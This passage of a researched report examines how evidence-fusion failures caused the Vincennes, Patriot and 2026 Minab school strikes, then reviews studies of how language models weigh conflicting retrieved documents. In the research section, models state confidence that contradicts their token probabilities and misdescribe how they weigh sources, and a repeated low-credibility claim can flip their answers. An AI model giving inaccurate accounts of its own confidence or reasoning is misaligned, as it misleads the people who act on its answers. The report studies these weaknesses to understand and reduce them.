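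In the final minute, an operator repeatedly reported that the plane was descending. Three others agreed, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that they may not have reached that view independently. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the plane climbing. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude.

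Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation: the operator may have called out the plane's distance and others took it for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two figures himself. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet for a different reason. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Several other crew members remembered the same figure, and their agreement may have the same cause.

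The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, because the plane was approaching and had not answered warnings. Rogers had held fire when the plane was 20 miles away, then decided to shoot within about 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, which gives Crist's view some support. But by then Rogers was also running out of time to use his missiles, so he might have fired even without the report.

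Fogarty's inquiry, conducted by the US military itself, found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received, but that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. The ship's location is disputed. The crew told the airliner in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places it in Iranian waters.

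### A friendly jet that sent no signal

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Another battery shot down a US fighter and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both losses and a third incident in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

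Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query to show that they are friendly. The Tornado's equipment had failed, and FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the suspected cause was a power loss that the crew could not see. In a statement to Parliament, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) also blamed the Patriot's broad criteria for classifying objects as anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had generally performed "very poorly" and that training exercises had already revealed the problem.

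How much a missing reply should count depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. The rarity of missiles also matters. The board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged and about 41,000 friendly flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per missile. Suppose the software is 1,000 times more likely to classify a real missile as a missile than to classify a friendly aircraft as one. With prior odds of 1:4,000, a missile classification raises the probability of a missile to only 20%. The table shows what a missing reply adds, if missiles never reply and reply failures are unrelated to classification errors.

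| Share of friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Likelihood ratio of a missing reply | Probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 96% |
| 10% | 10 | 71% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |

Designers had built the system to handle heavy missile attacks, in which most objects approaching a battery would be missiles. It worked largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. The batteries also had little outside information to correct a mistake, because different air defence systems could not reliably share or match what they were tracking. The board said a battery could be "very much alone". It recommended repairing the identification system, improving the links between systems and giving operators more control. It also noted that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the incidents had happened.

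### How the mechanisms overlapped

All four cases involved more than one kind of failure.

| Mechanism | Clearest example | Other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Copied source | Almost 100 reports from Curveball | Belgrade coordinates checked against the same coordinates; possibly the Vincennes crew's reports of a descent |
| Shared database error | The embassy's old address in every database that listed it | None |
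| Ignored contradiction | The airliner's recorded climb | The wall in Curveball's story; the officer's doubts about the Belgrade target |
| Missing signal | The Tornado's failure to identify itself | The airliner's failure to answer radio warnings |

The airliner's silence probably had an innocent explanation. Fogarty thought that its pilots were too busy after take-off to listen to the emergency frequency.

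A better formula for combining evidence would not alone have prevented most of these mistakes. Conservative fusion would have kept confidence from growing as Curveball's reports accumulated, but it assumes that a source's stated uncertainty is honest, so it would not have exposed a fabricator. In Belgrade, it could not have corrected an address that was wrong in every database, though a call to someone who had visited the embassy could have. The Vincennes's computer, however, already had the correct altitude, so software that compared spoken reports with the recorded track could have flagged the conflict. Crowe recommended looking into a simpler fix, showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

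### Why inquiries cannot show how often fusion fails

These four cases are weak evidence of how often such failures occur, because governments hold inquiries after disasters, not when an estimate relies on one informant who turns out to be honest. The WMD Commission warned that hindsight makes it easy to forget how difficult intelligence work is. The Canadian study of intelligence forecasts is better evidence on error rates because it counted successes as well as failures.

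Even when an inquiry gives totals, the error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights, or about one per 20,000 flights. But the board's summary describes only 11 Patriot engagements of missiles or aircraft, and two of them (18%) were mistakes. Tenet said the campaign against Yugoslavia had struck many hundreds of targets with very few errors. But according to Time, the CIA had selected only one target in the whole campaign, the building that turned out to be the embassy.

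Near misses would help fill the gap, but they leave fewer records. Fogarty's report mentions one from 8 June 1988, less than a month before the Vincennes fired. Another US warship, the Halyburton, challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai and told it to turn. The pilot obeyed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers formally protested, and the US embassy sent a letter of apology.

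## What does the Minab school strike show about AI-assisted targeting?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's target database reportedly still listed the building as part of a naval base, although walls had separated the two for about ten years. A US analyst reportedly noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the database. The strike quickly became a test case for AI in targeting because US planners were using the Maven Smart System. But the known error was in a record that people maintained, and accounts differ on how much the software contributed.

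### The strike and who has accepted blame

A UN fact-finding mission places the attack between 10.30 and 11.30 am. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that two munitions hit the school, the second striking the upper floor after children had moved there. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose two sons were pupils, told the Washington Post that he was waiting at the front door when the first explosion threw him backwards. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* includes his account and notes that a media organisation with government ties was present at the interview.

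The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". A Reuters investigation published in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, supports this. It found that the school and at least six buildings in the neighbouring military compound were the only places hit within 5 kilometres over three days. Four of the five munitions experts Reuters consulted thought a missile filmed hitting the compound was probably a Tomahawk, which the US has and Iran and Israel do not. The missiles therefore probably hit their intended targets, and the mistake was in identifying the school building.

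Counts of the dead vary. The Iranian Red Crescent gave a figure of 175 in March, and Iranian state media said 168, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press story on CP24. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, which *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from the activist outlet Crust News, breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The UN mission's figures are similar. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports them as more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

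That similarity is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the mission's sources included official Iranian statements. Early official figures also contained mistakes. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) quotes an announcement that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, 66 boys and 54 girls, but those two figures add up to 120. Human Rights Watch (2026) provided a partial check by matching some names on lists of the dead to body bags and caskets.

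The US government had not accepted responsibility by mid-September. President Trump first blamed Iran and said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and directs the war, went further, testifying that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Unnamed sources had told several news organisations in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US responsible.

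A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first draft of the full inquiry report in April. According to a Bloomberg story summarised by Crust News, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be released until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Most public information about how the school became a target therefore comes from unnamed officials describing documents that outsiders cannot check.

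### How the school stayed on the target list

Evidence that the building was a school accumulated over a decade, and most of it was public. The Post and Reuters reconstructed the dates below from satellite images and archived web pages, except for the 2019 note, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes based on a Los Angeles Times report.

| When | Evidence |
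|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Walls and separate entrances divide the building from the naval base |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Satellite images show brightly painted outer walls |
| 2019 | A US analyst reportedly records the changes in a separate intelligence tool |
| 2025 | The school's website shows girls in class; in December, a satellite image appears to show people in the schoolyard |

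A local business listing also had a photograph of the alley with a sign reading "Girls School". But some of the public information suggested a military connection. The school belonged to a network affiliated with the Revolutionary Guard, and its website gave its address as "behind Asef Brigade", apparently a missile unit. Cooper testified that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Reuters could not confirm whether the Guard was still using the compound. Such facts are evidence about the school's neighbours but weak evidence about what was inside its walls.

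Central Command officers worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch. The DIA keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. The agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, one person familiar with the process told the Post. The central database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

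An entry becomes less reliable as it ages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an entry was 99% likely to be right when someone last checked it ten years ago, and 3% of such buildings leave military use each year. The chance that the building is still military is then 0.99 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 73%. If murals and playground markings are 50 times as common at civilian buildings as at military ones, a recent image that shows them lowers the chance to 5%. If only 1% of buildings leave military use each year, the chance is 90% before the image and 15% after it. At either rate, a single recent image reverses the judgment.

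Planners may have had such an image. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery they used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the walls and murals had appeared. The imagery's age would then have been only part of the problem, because someone also had to notice what it showed.

An analyst reportedly did notice the problem, but the tool holding the analyst's note did not feed the target database, so the note had no effect on the outcome. No fusion rule could have helped, because the note was never an input. Dempster's rule, for example, would have produced a large conflict value K only if it had combined the note with the database entry. Officials reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. If each review started from that entry, the reviews were no more independent than the circular check before the Belgrade embassy bombing.

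A more general warning apparently did get through. Three unnamed sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. An alert that intelligence was old would not have identified the building as a school, but it was a reason to check the target again. If CNN's sources are right, linking the databases would have fixed only part of what went wrong.

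### What Maven adds

Maven began in the 2010s as Project Maven, a system Google designed to help analysts find useful information in huge amounts of video. Google withdrew in 2018 under pressure from employees, and Palantir took over, according to Defense One. The current version puts data from many sources on one map and helps plan attacks. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, saying that Maven identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and generates options for routes and weapons.

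Every US regional command uses Maven. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary moved to make it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. GZERO Media (2026) reports her view that this speed is quietly eroding people's ability to cross-check.

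In the planning for Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Post. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even if each target had a 99.9% chance of being correctly identified, 1,000 targets would include one mistake on average, and the chance of at least one would be 63% if the errors were independent.

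One known mistake isn't enough to calculate the error rate, because someone would also have to check the other targets. News organisations have reported damage to other civilian facilities, but the White House says every target was legitimate.

### Did people or software cause the mistake?

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told the news site Semafor that human analysts were to blame. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list built over decades. The military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed changes in the satellite imagery, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti suggests that software would probably have avoided this error,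 since an internet search could have found the school.

By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review were giving Bloomberg a broader explanation, citing flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The partisan newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their account in detail. Maven had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

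Both accounts can be true. Semafor's sources explain how the wrong entry survived until 2026, and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it in the final days. Bloomberg's sources were probably closer to the evidence, since Semafor's account relies heavily on how the military normally selects and reviews targets. Still, the summaries of Bloomberg's reporting don't show how much weight the review gives each cause. The newsletter's headline that the Pentagon blames AI overstates a finding that AI was one of several causes.

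Planners who expect a warning from software that does not check for the problem can become more confident without any new evidence. For example, the ten-year-old entry has a 73% chance of still being right. If planners believe that the software flags nine in ten outdated entries and never flags a sound one, they will treat the absence of a flag as having a likelihood ratio of 10, and their confidence will rise to 96%. But if the software does not check for outdated entries, there will be no flag either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance is still 73%.

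There were also fewer people who might have caught the error. Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. According to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the department's civilian protection centre shed most of its employees and got rid of a database of records. At the same time, it was building an AI assistant to speed up its work.

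Two people with long experience of targeting have criticised the humans in charge. Wes Bryant, a former adviser at that centre, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He had also told the Post that the biggest challenge with such models is feeding them current and accurate data.

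### What is still unknown

It is unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that it did. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site had probably been on a target list already. Both accounts could be true, because Maven could have recommended a site from an old list. It is also unclear whether Claude, the language model then built into Maven, handled any information about the site. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes its job as scanning and summarising documents.

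The name of the person who approved the strike is not public. Cooper said in March that people always make the final decisions, and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person did so here. But a person who approves a target after seeing only the old entry adds no evidence about what the building is. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether this included vetting. One former intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

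Unnamed sources also disagree about what the military thought the building was. One told the Post that planners had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether planners had confused the building with the depot. In other accounts, the target was a naval facility. Knowing which label planners used would help show whether the mistake was one outdated entry or a mix-up between two entries.

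A review of all the intelligence might settle some of this. CNN's sources said the military normally orders one after a notable strike, usually from the DIA, but had not done so by early July. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this review and was taking longer because the failures went back years.

### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. Palantir says the software looks for problems "that human review missed". The military has also added more open-source information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before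 a strike.

The open-source information may matter most. Better software might find something people overlooked in the old entry and image, but a website or business listing is new evidence from a different source. It could have exposed the mistake at Minab even if nobody had written the 2019 note.

More flags will also mean more work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are outdated, and the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones. Analysts then get about 59 flags, only nine of them for outdated targets, and one outdated target goes unflagged. Checking 59 sites is not much work for finding nine mistakes, but it takes time, and CNN's sources say commanders bypassed the earlier warnings to save time.

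Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school that the database lists as a naval building, someone still has to update the entry. Until then, anyone who takes the target directly from the database will get the old description.

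## How do language models weigh documents that disagree?

A language model receives the documents and the question together, and the calculation that produces its answer also determines how much each document counts. It has no separate step for combining evidence or measuring conflict, and nobody specifies a likelihood ratio. Researchers mostly study the weighing by changing the documents and recording how the answer changes. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, answers changed with the name of the source, but also with the order of the documents and the number of times a passage appeared.

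### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Retrieval fetches documents and places them in the model's input. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the model must answer Yes or No to whether a building is in military use. A researcher can measure its confidence in "Yes" in three ways. The first is token probability, which is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The second is repeated sampling, which means running the model many times with some randomness and counting how often it answers "Yes". The third is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

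For a one-word answer, token probability and repeated sampling give nearly the same confidence estimate, because sampling draws from the token probabilities. The two can differ when the model reasons at length first, since each run may reach a different answer. The confidence a model states is generated like any other text, so training can make the model likely to write "90%" whether or not such answers are right 90% of the time.

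A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 500 medical exam questions with the right answer removed. Meta's Llama-3-8B stated 97% confidence on average, but the token probability of its chosen option averaged 28%, little more than the 25% that an even split over the four options would give. For OpenAI's GPT-4o the two figures were close, at 86% and 88%, but both overstated its accuracy, since it gave the appropriate response only 38% of the time.

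The answer a model favors also depends on whether it is asked to produce an answer or rate several. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's trivia test, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to produce was also the one it rated highest on only 592 of 1,000 questions. Their method therefore rescales the model's ratings of rival answers and averages each with the share of repeated samples that gave that answer. With 10 calls to the model, the method was better calibrated than repeated sampling with 100. The questions came without documents, so the results are about measuring a model's confidence, not how it weighs evidence.

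### A document against what the model learned

A document can contradict another document or what the model learned in training. In the second case, the answer the model would give without documents acts as a prior, and the model may be right to resist the document.

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, tested this with 12 health claims and four models. Each model first rated a claim on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It then wrote a counter-claim to its own position, and the researchers presented that counter-claim as coming from one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. They also varied the evidence over four levels, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated randomised trial of 8,200. The model then rated the original claim again. The researchers scored the result as:

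trust elasticity = points moved towards the counter-claim / (source level × evidence level)

They report that scores on clearly false claims, such as that 5G signals break up human DNA, were near zero for all four models. The division makes this result look better than it is, because a model that always moved one point would score only 0.27 when averaged over the 16 combinations of source and evidence. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.26 on the clearly false claims, about what such a model would score. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 0.02, so it barely moved.

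By the same arithmetic, a model that always shifts by two points would score 0.54. Grok-3 scored 0.55 on a claim about fasting and 0.54 on one about the ketogenic diet. On both claims, when the evidence was weak, a more prestigious source never moved it further. It seems to have shifted by about two points regardless of the source. Llama scored 1.49 out of a possible 1.63 on a claim about stretching before exercise. It could score that high only if even the Reddit user's pilot study moved it by several points.

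Conflict sometimes had the opposite effect, making a model more committed to its first position. On average this happened to Qwen on two topics and to Llama on three, with scores between −0.02 and −0.16. The paper's appendix describes much stronger effects of this kind, but its summary table shows the models moving towards the counter-claim in most of those cases. Becoming more committed was sometimes reasonable. On step counts, for example, Qwen's counter-claim was that walking 10,000 steps a day raises the risk of death compared with walking 7,500. Each model wrote its own counter-claims, so differences between models may also reflect how persuasive those counter-claims were.

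Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, reports that larger models' answers change less when the models receive documents. The probability of "Yes" moved by an average of 0.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 7.5 for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters. But these figures nearly match the change in each model's overall average, where increases and decreases cancel out. Llama reversed its answer on 12% of the questions, so its typical change was probably larger than 0.7 points. These figures are therefore not enough to show that larger models respond less to documents.

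### Majority, order and source

Naphade built 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with about nine web paragraphs for each. When four models received all the paragraphs for a question, they gave the answer that the majority of paragraphs supported 68% to 73% of the time. This doesn't show that the models counted the paragraphs on each side, because the majority view online is probably also more common in their training data. A model that ignored the paragraphs might therefore give the same answer fairly often.

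Order had a small effect in the same study. When a model received one paragraph on each side, it kept its original answer more often if the supporting paragraph came first. For Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 3.5%.

The effect of source labels is clearer because Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested it with fictional facts that no model could have learned. They gave 13 models pairs of tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and asked for that detail. They then added invented sources and measured how far the models' answer probabilities moved. Overall, the models gave most weight to government bodies, then to newspapers, and least to named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Every model also gave more weight to a table with a source than to one marked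 as having no source.

An analyst might find this ranking sensible, but the experiment cannot show that the weights are right, because invented sources have no track record.

Models' descriptions of how they weigh their sources are unreliable. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which of nine paragraphs would change its answer most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

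### Do copies count as new evidence?

In the building example, a copied report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change confidence. Naphade compared copies with new evidence by giving each model up to ten documents that all opposed its original answer. The documents either came from different web pages or were all paraphrases of a single page. The table shows how often the model reversed its answer.

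| Model | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With only one or two documents, distinct ones reversed Llama's answer more often than paraphrases did, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. Part of the paraphrases' advantage may arise because an OpenAI model wrote them. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured text written by language models. This advantage also weakened when the input already contained a document on each side. Distinct documents then influenced Llama more, although paraphrases still sometimes had more effect on the smaller models.

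Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, ruled out differences in wording as an explanation by presenting the same 160 words from one source either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of question. In seven of eight comparisons, this increase was larger than the gain from lengthening a single record from 40 words to the full 160.

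Some of that effect came from differences in the number of slots, headings and tokens. When the researchers made these equal in both versions, the increase shrank to between 1 and 13 points, though it stayed positive in all 16 comparisons. Plain copying had a larger effect, with four copies of one passage moving six models' choices by 9 to 52 points.

For scale, moving from 50% to 70% takes a likelihood ratio of 2.3. The models therefore gave real weight to repetition, in some cases as much as they would give to new evidence. But the effect was too inconsistent to correct with a fixed discount. Liu and colleagues also wrote four texts in different styles from one marketing brief for a fictional product. Presenting the texts as four records instead of one raised the product's probability by 27 points for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini but lowered it by 4 for Mistral-7B. With four texts from independent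 sources, separating the records raised the probability by 41 points for Qwen3-8B in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order.

There is evidence that extra copies of a document can be harmless. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) gave models up to five copies of the same document and found almost no change in their accuracy, except for small gains in a 1-billion-parameter model and a small loss in a 3-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues describe the setting as benign, and repetition can do less harm when nobody is promoting a wrong answer.

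Together, the two sets of results suggest that copies can make a model overconfident. But none of these experiments measured both confidence and accuracy as the number of copies grew, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Their further training of the model reduced this repetition bias by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences, whether or not those preferences were deserved.

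Liu and colleagues propose a fix outside the model, in which software groups the records by origin before generation, removes exact copies, keeps any additional details and gives each group one record. Somebody still has to supply the grouping, and they prove that no program can always recover the origin from the text alone. Two standard programs for detecting duplicate text missed every link between the rewritten marketing texts. A program that compares meanings found them, but the researchers had built those texts from structured templates, which made the links easier to find. Grouping can also wrongly merge separate sources, and merging four of them into one record cut their influence by 9 to 32 points.

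### When the documents do not settle the question

A search can return documents that are accurate and on topic but do not answer the question. Deka and Singh (2026) studied this in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* by having models label 1,752 health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed by the evidence. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and gave the models the best-matching abstracts. The table shows macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the three labels equal weight.

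| Evidence given | Language models | Smaller trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.331 | 0.547 |
| Retrieved abstracts | 0.343 | 0.386 |
| Reference evidence | 0.648 | 0.692 |

The models could use good evidence when they had it, but the search often failed to find it. Where the original source paper was known, it appeared among the top ten results only 22% of the time. Retrieval helped with claims drawn from scientific abstracts but often misled the models on broader public-health claims, where the deciding evidence might be a news report or official guidance. The study is a better test of irrelevant evidence than of conflicting evidence, but a fusion system faces the same problem when it counts a document as evidence merely because it mentions the right building.

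Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each exam question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted how often five models chose it. A confident error here is a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 0.8.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 0.86 | 43% |
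| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 0.87 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 0.69 | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 1.00 | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16% | 0.97 | 83% |

GPT-5 declined to answer half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, because its answers came with lower stated confidence. Ranking the models by refusals alone would have put them in the wrong order for anyone who acts only on high-confidence answers.

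The test is somewhat unfair to the models because the researchers removed an answer option but kept all the facts about the patient. A model could have enough information to work out the right diagnosis, find it missing from the list, and have no accurate option to choose. This may partly explain the low refusal rates, but the confident errors are harder to excuse.

### Fusing the documents outside the model

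Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, put an explicit fusion rule between retrieval and the answer. A small model, Llama-3-8B, reads each of five retrieved passages and scores how strongly it supports each candidate answer. If the scores for M candidates are e1, e2 and so on, the system converts them into belief masses:

S = e1 + e2 + … + eM + M

mass on candidate j = ej / S, and mass on "don't know" = M / S

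An irrelevant passage scores zero for every candidate, so all its mass goes to "don't know". The system then combines the passages with a variant of Dempster's rule, which moves 60% of the conflict K to "don't know" instead of discarding K, and rescales the rest. A larger model answers directly if the final mass on "don't know" is below 0.35, describes the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to give a definite answer if it is 0.65 or higher.

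The researchers tested the system on questions with unreliable or contradictory passages. They compared it with plain retrieval and two systems that check their evidence. Self-RAG critiques the passages and its own answer, and Corrective RAG takes further steps when retrieval looks poor.

| System | Answers with an unsupported claim | Conflicts properly reported | No definite answer | Expected calibration error |
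|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 0.245 |
| Self-RAG | 52.1% | 28.4% | 18.4% | 0.182 |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% | 0.154 |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% | 0.122 |

EvidentialRAG did best on every measure of reliability and took only 1.7 times as long as plain retrieval. On ordinary questions it was about as accurate as Corrective RAG. Much of the improvement, though, comes from giving definite answers less often. If all the unsupported claims were in definite answers, they affected about 60% of Corrective RAG's definite answers and 57% of EvidentialRAG's. Hossain and colleagues reply that a separate factuality score also rose, from 38.5 to 47.1, so the gain probably doesn't come only from refusing more often.

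The results depended on how the system handled conflict. With the ordinary Dempster's rule, 45.6% of answers contained an unsupported claim and the calibration error was 0.195. Moving all of K to "don't know", as Yager's rule does, worked about as well as moving 60%. This is consistent with the earlier result that Dempster's rule is calibrated for independent reports with known accuracy. The masses here are a small model's scores, which nobody has checked against how often each passage is right, and extra caution may compensate for that.

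The system treats every passage as equally reliable and, by design, counts differently worded passages that give the same answer as additional support, so it does not discount copies. Suppose one passage puts 0.8 on military use and 0.2 on "don't know", and another puts 0.8 on civilian use. The conflict is 0.64, the mass on "don't know" is 0.42, and the system reports a disagreement. If a paraphrase of the first passage arrives next, "don't know" falls to 0.22 and military use rises to 0.71, so the system answers "military" without mentioning the conflict. If the paraphrase arrives before the civilian passage instead, "don't know" ends at 0.47 and the system reports the disagreement, so the order of the same three passages can determine whether the reader is warned.

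Raising the two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80 made the system answer more often, as expected. It should also have led to more mistakes, but the share of answers with an unsupported claim fell to 32.1%, which is hard to explain.

### Telling the model how good its evidence is

Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Calibration*, leave the fusing to the language model but give it a confidence figure for each piece of evidence. Their evidence comes from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "Spike is a sibling of Snoopy". A small model learns to choose useful chains of links and to predict how often each chain leads to a correct answer. The training target is:

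confidence = (0.5 + number of correct answers the chain leads to) / (1 + number of answers it leads to)

If the question asks for Snoopy's brother, following "sibling" leads to Spike and Belle. One of the two is right, which gives 1.5/3, or 0.50. Adding the condition "male" leaves only Spike, which gives 1.5/2, or 0.75. The main model, GPT-3.5-turbo in most of the tests, receives the chains with these figures and outputs its own confidence estimate.

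On WebQSP, a set of questions with answers in a knowledge graph, the expected calibration error was 0.045 with the simplest prompt. The error was 0.196 and 0.111 for two earlier systems that retrieve from the same kind of database, and 0.277 for the model without a database. When Lu and colleagues supplied the same evidence without the confidence figures, the error rose to 0.206 while accuracy hardly changed, which is strong evidence that the figures improved the calibration. On a harder set of questions, the error was 0.179, still better than the earlier systems but too high to rely on the stated confidence.

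The method does little to resolve conflict itself. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where Martin Luther King was raised. The small model gave a confidence of 0.8 both to a chain leading to his place of birth, Atlanta, and to one leading to his place of death, Memphis. They can't both be right, and equal scores don't help to choose between them. Given these scores, the main model gave Atlanta 0.8 and Memphis 0.1, presumably because it treated a birthplace as a better guide to where someone grew up. Without them, it had given 0.8 and 0.2.

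The training target also requires questions with known answers, which are far easier to produce for a database of public facts than for reports on what is inside a building.

### Asking for disagreements, caution or silence

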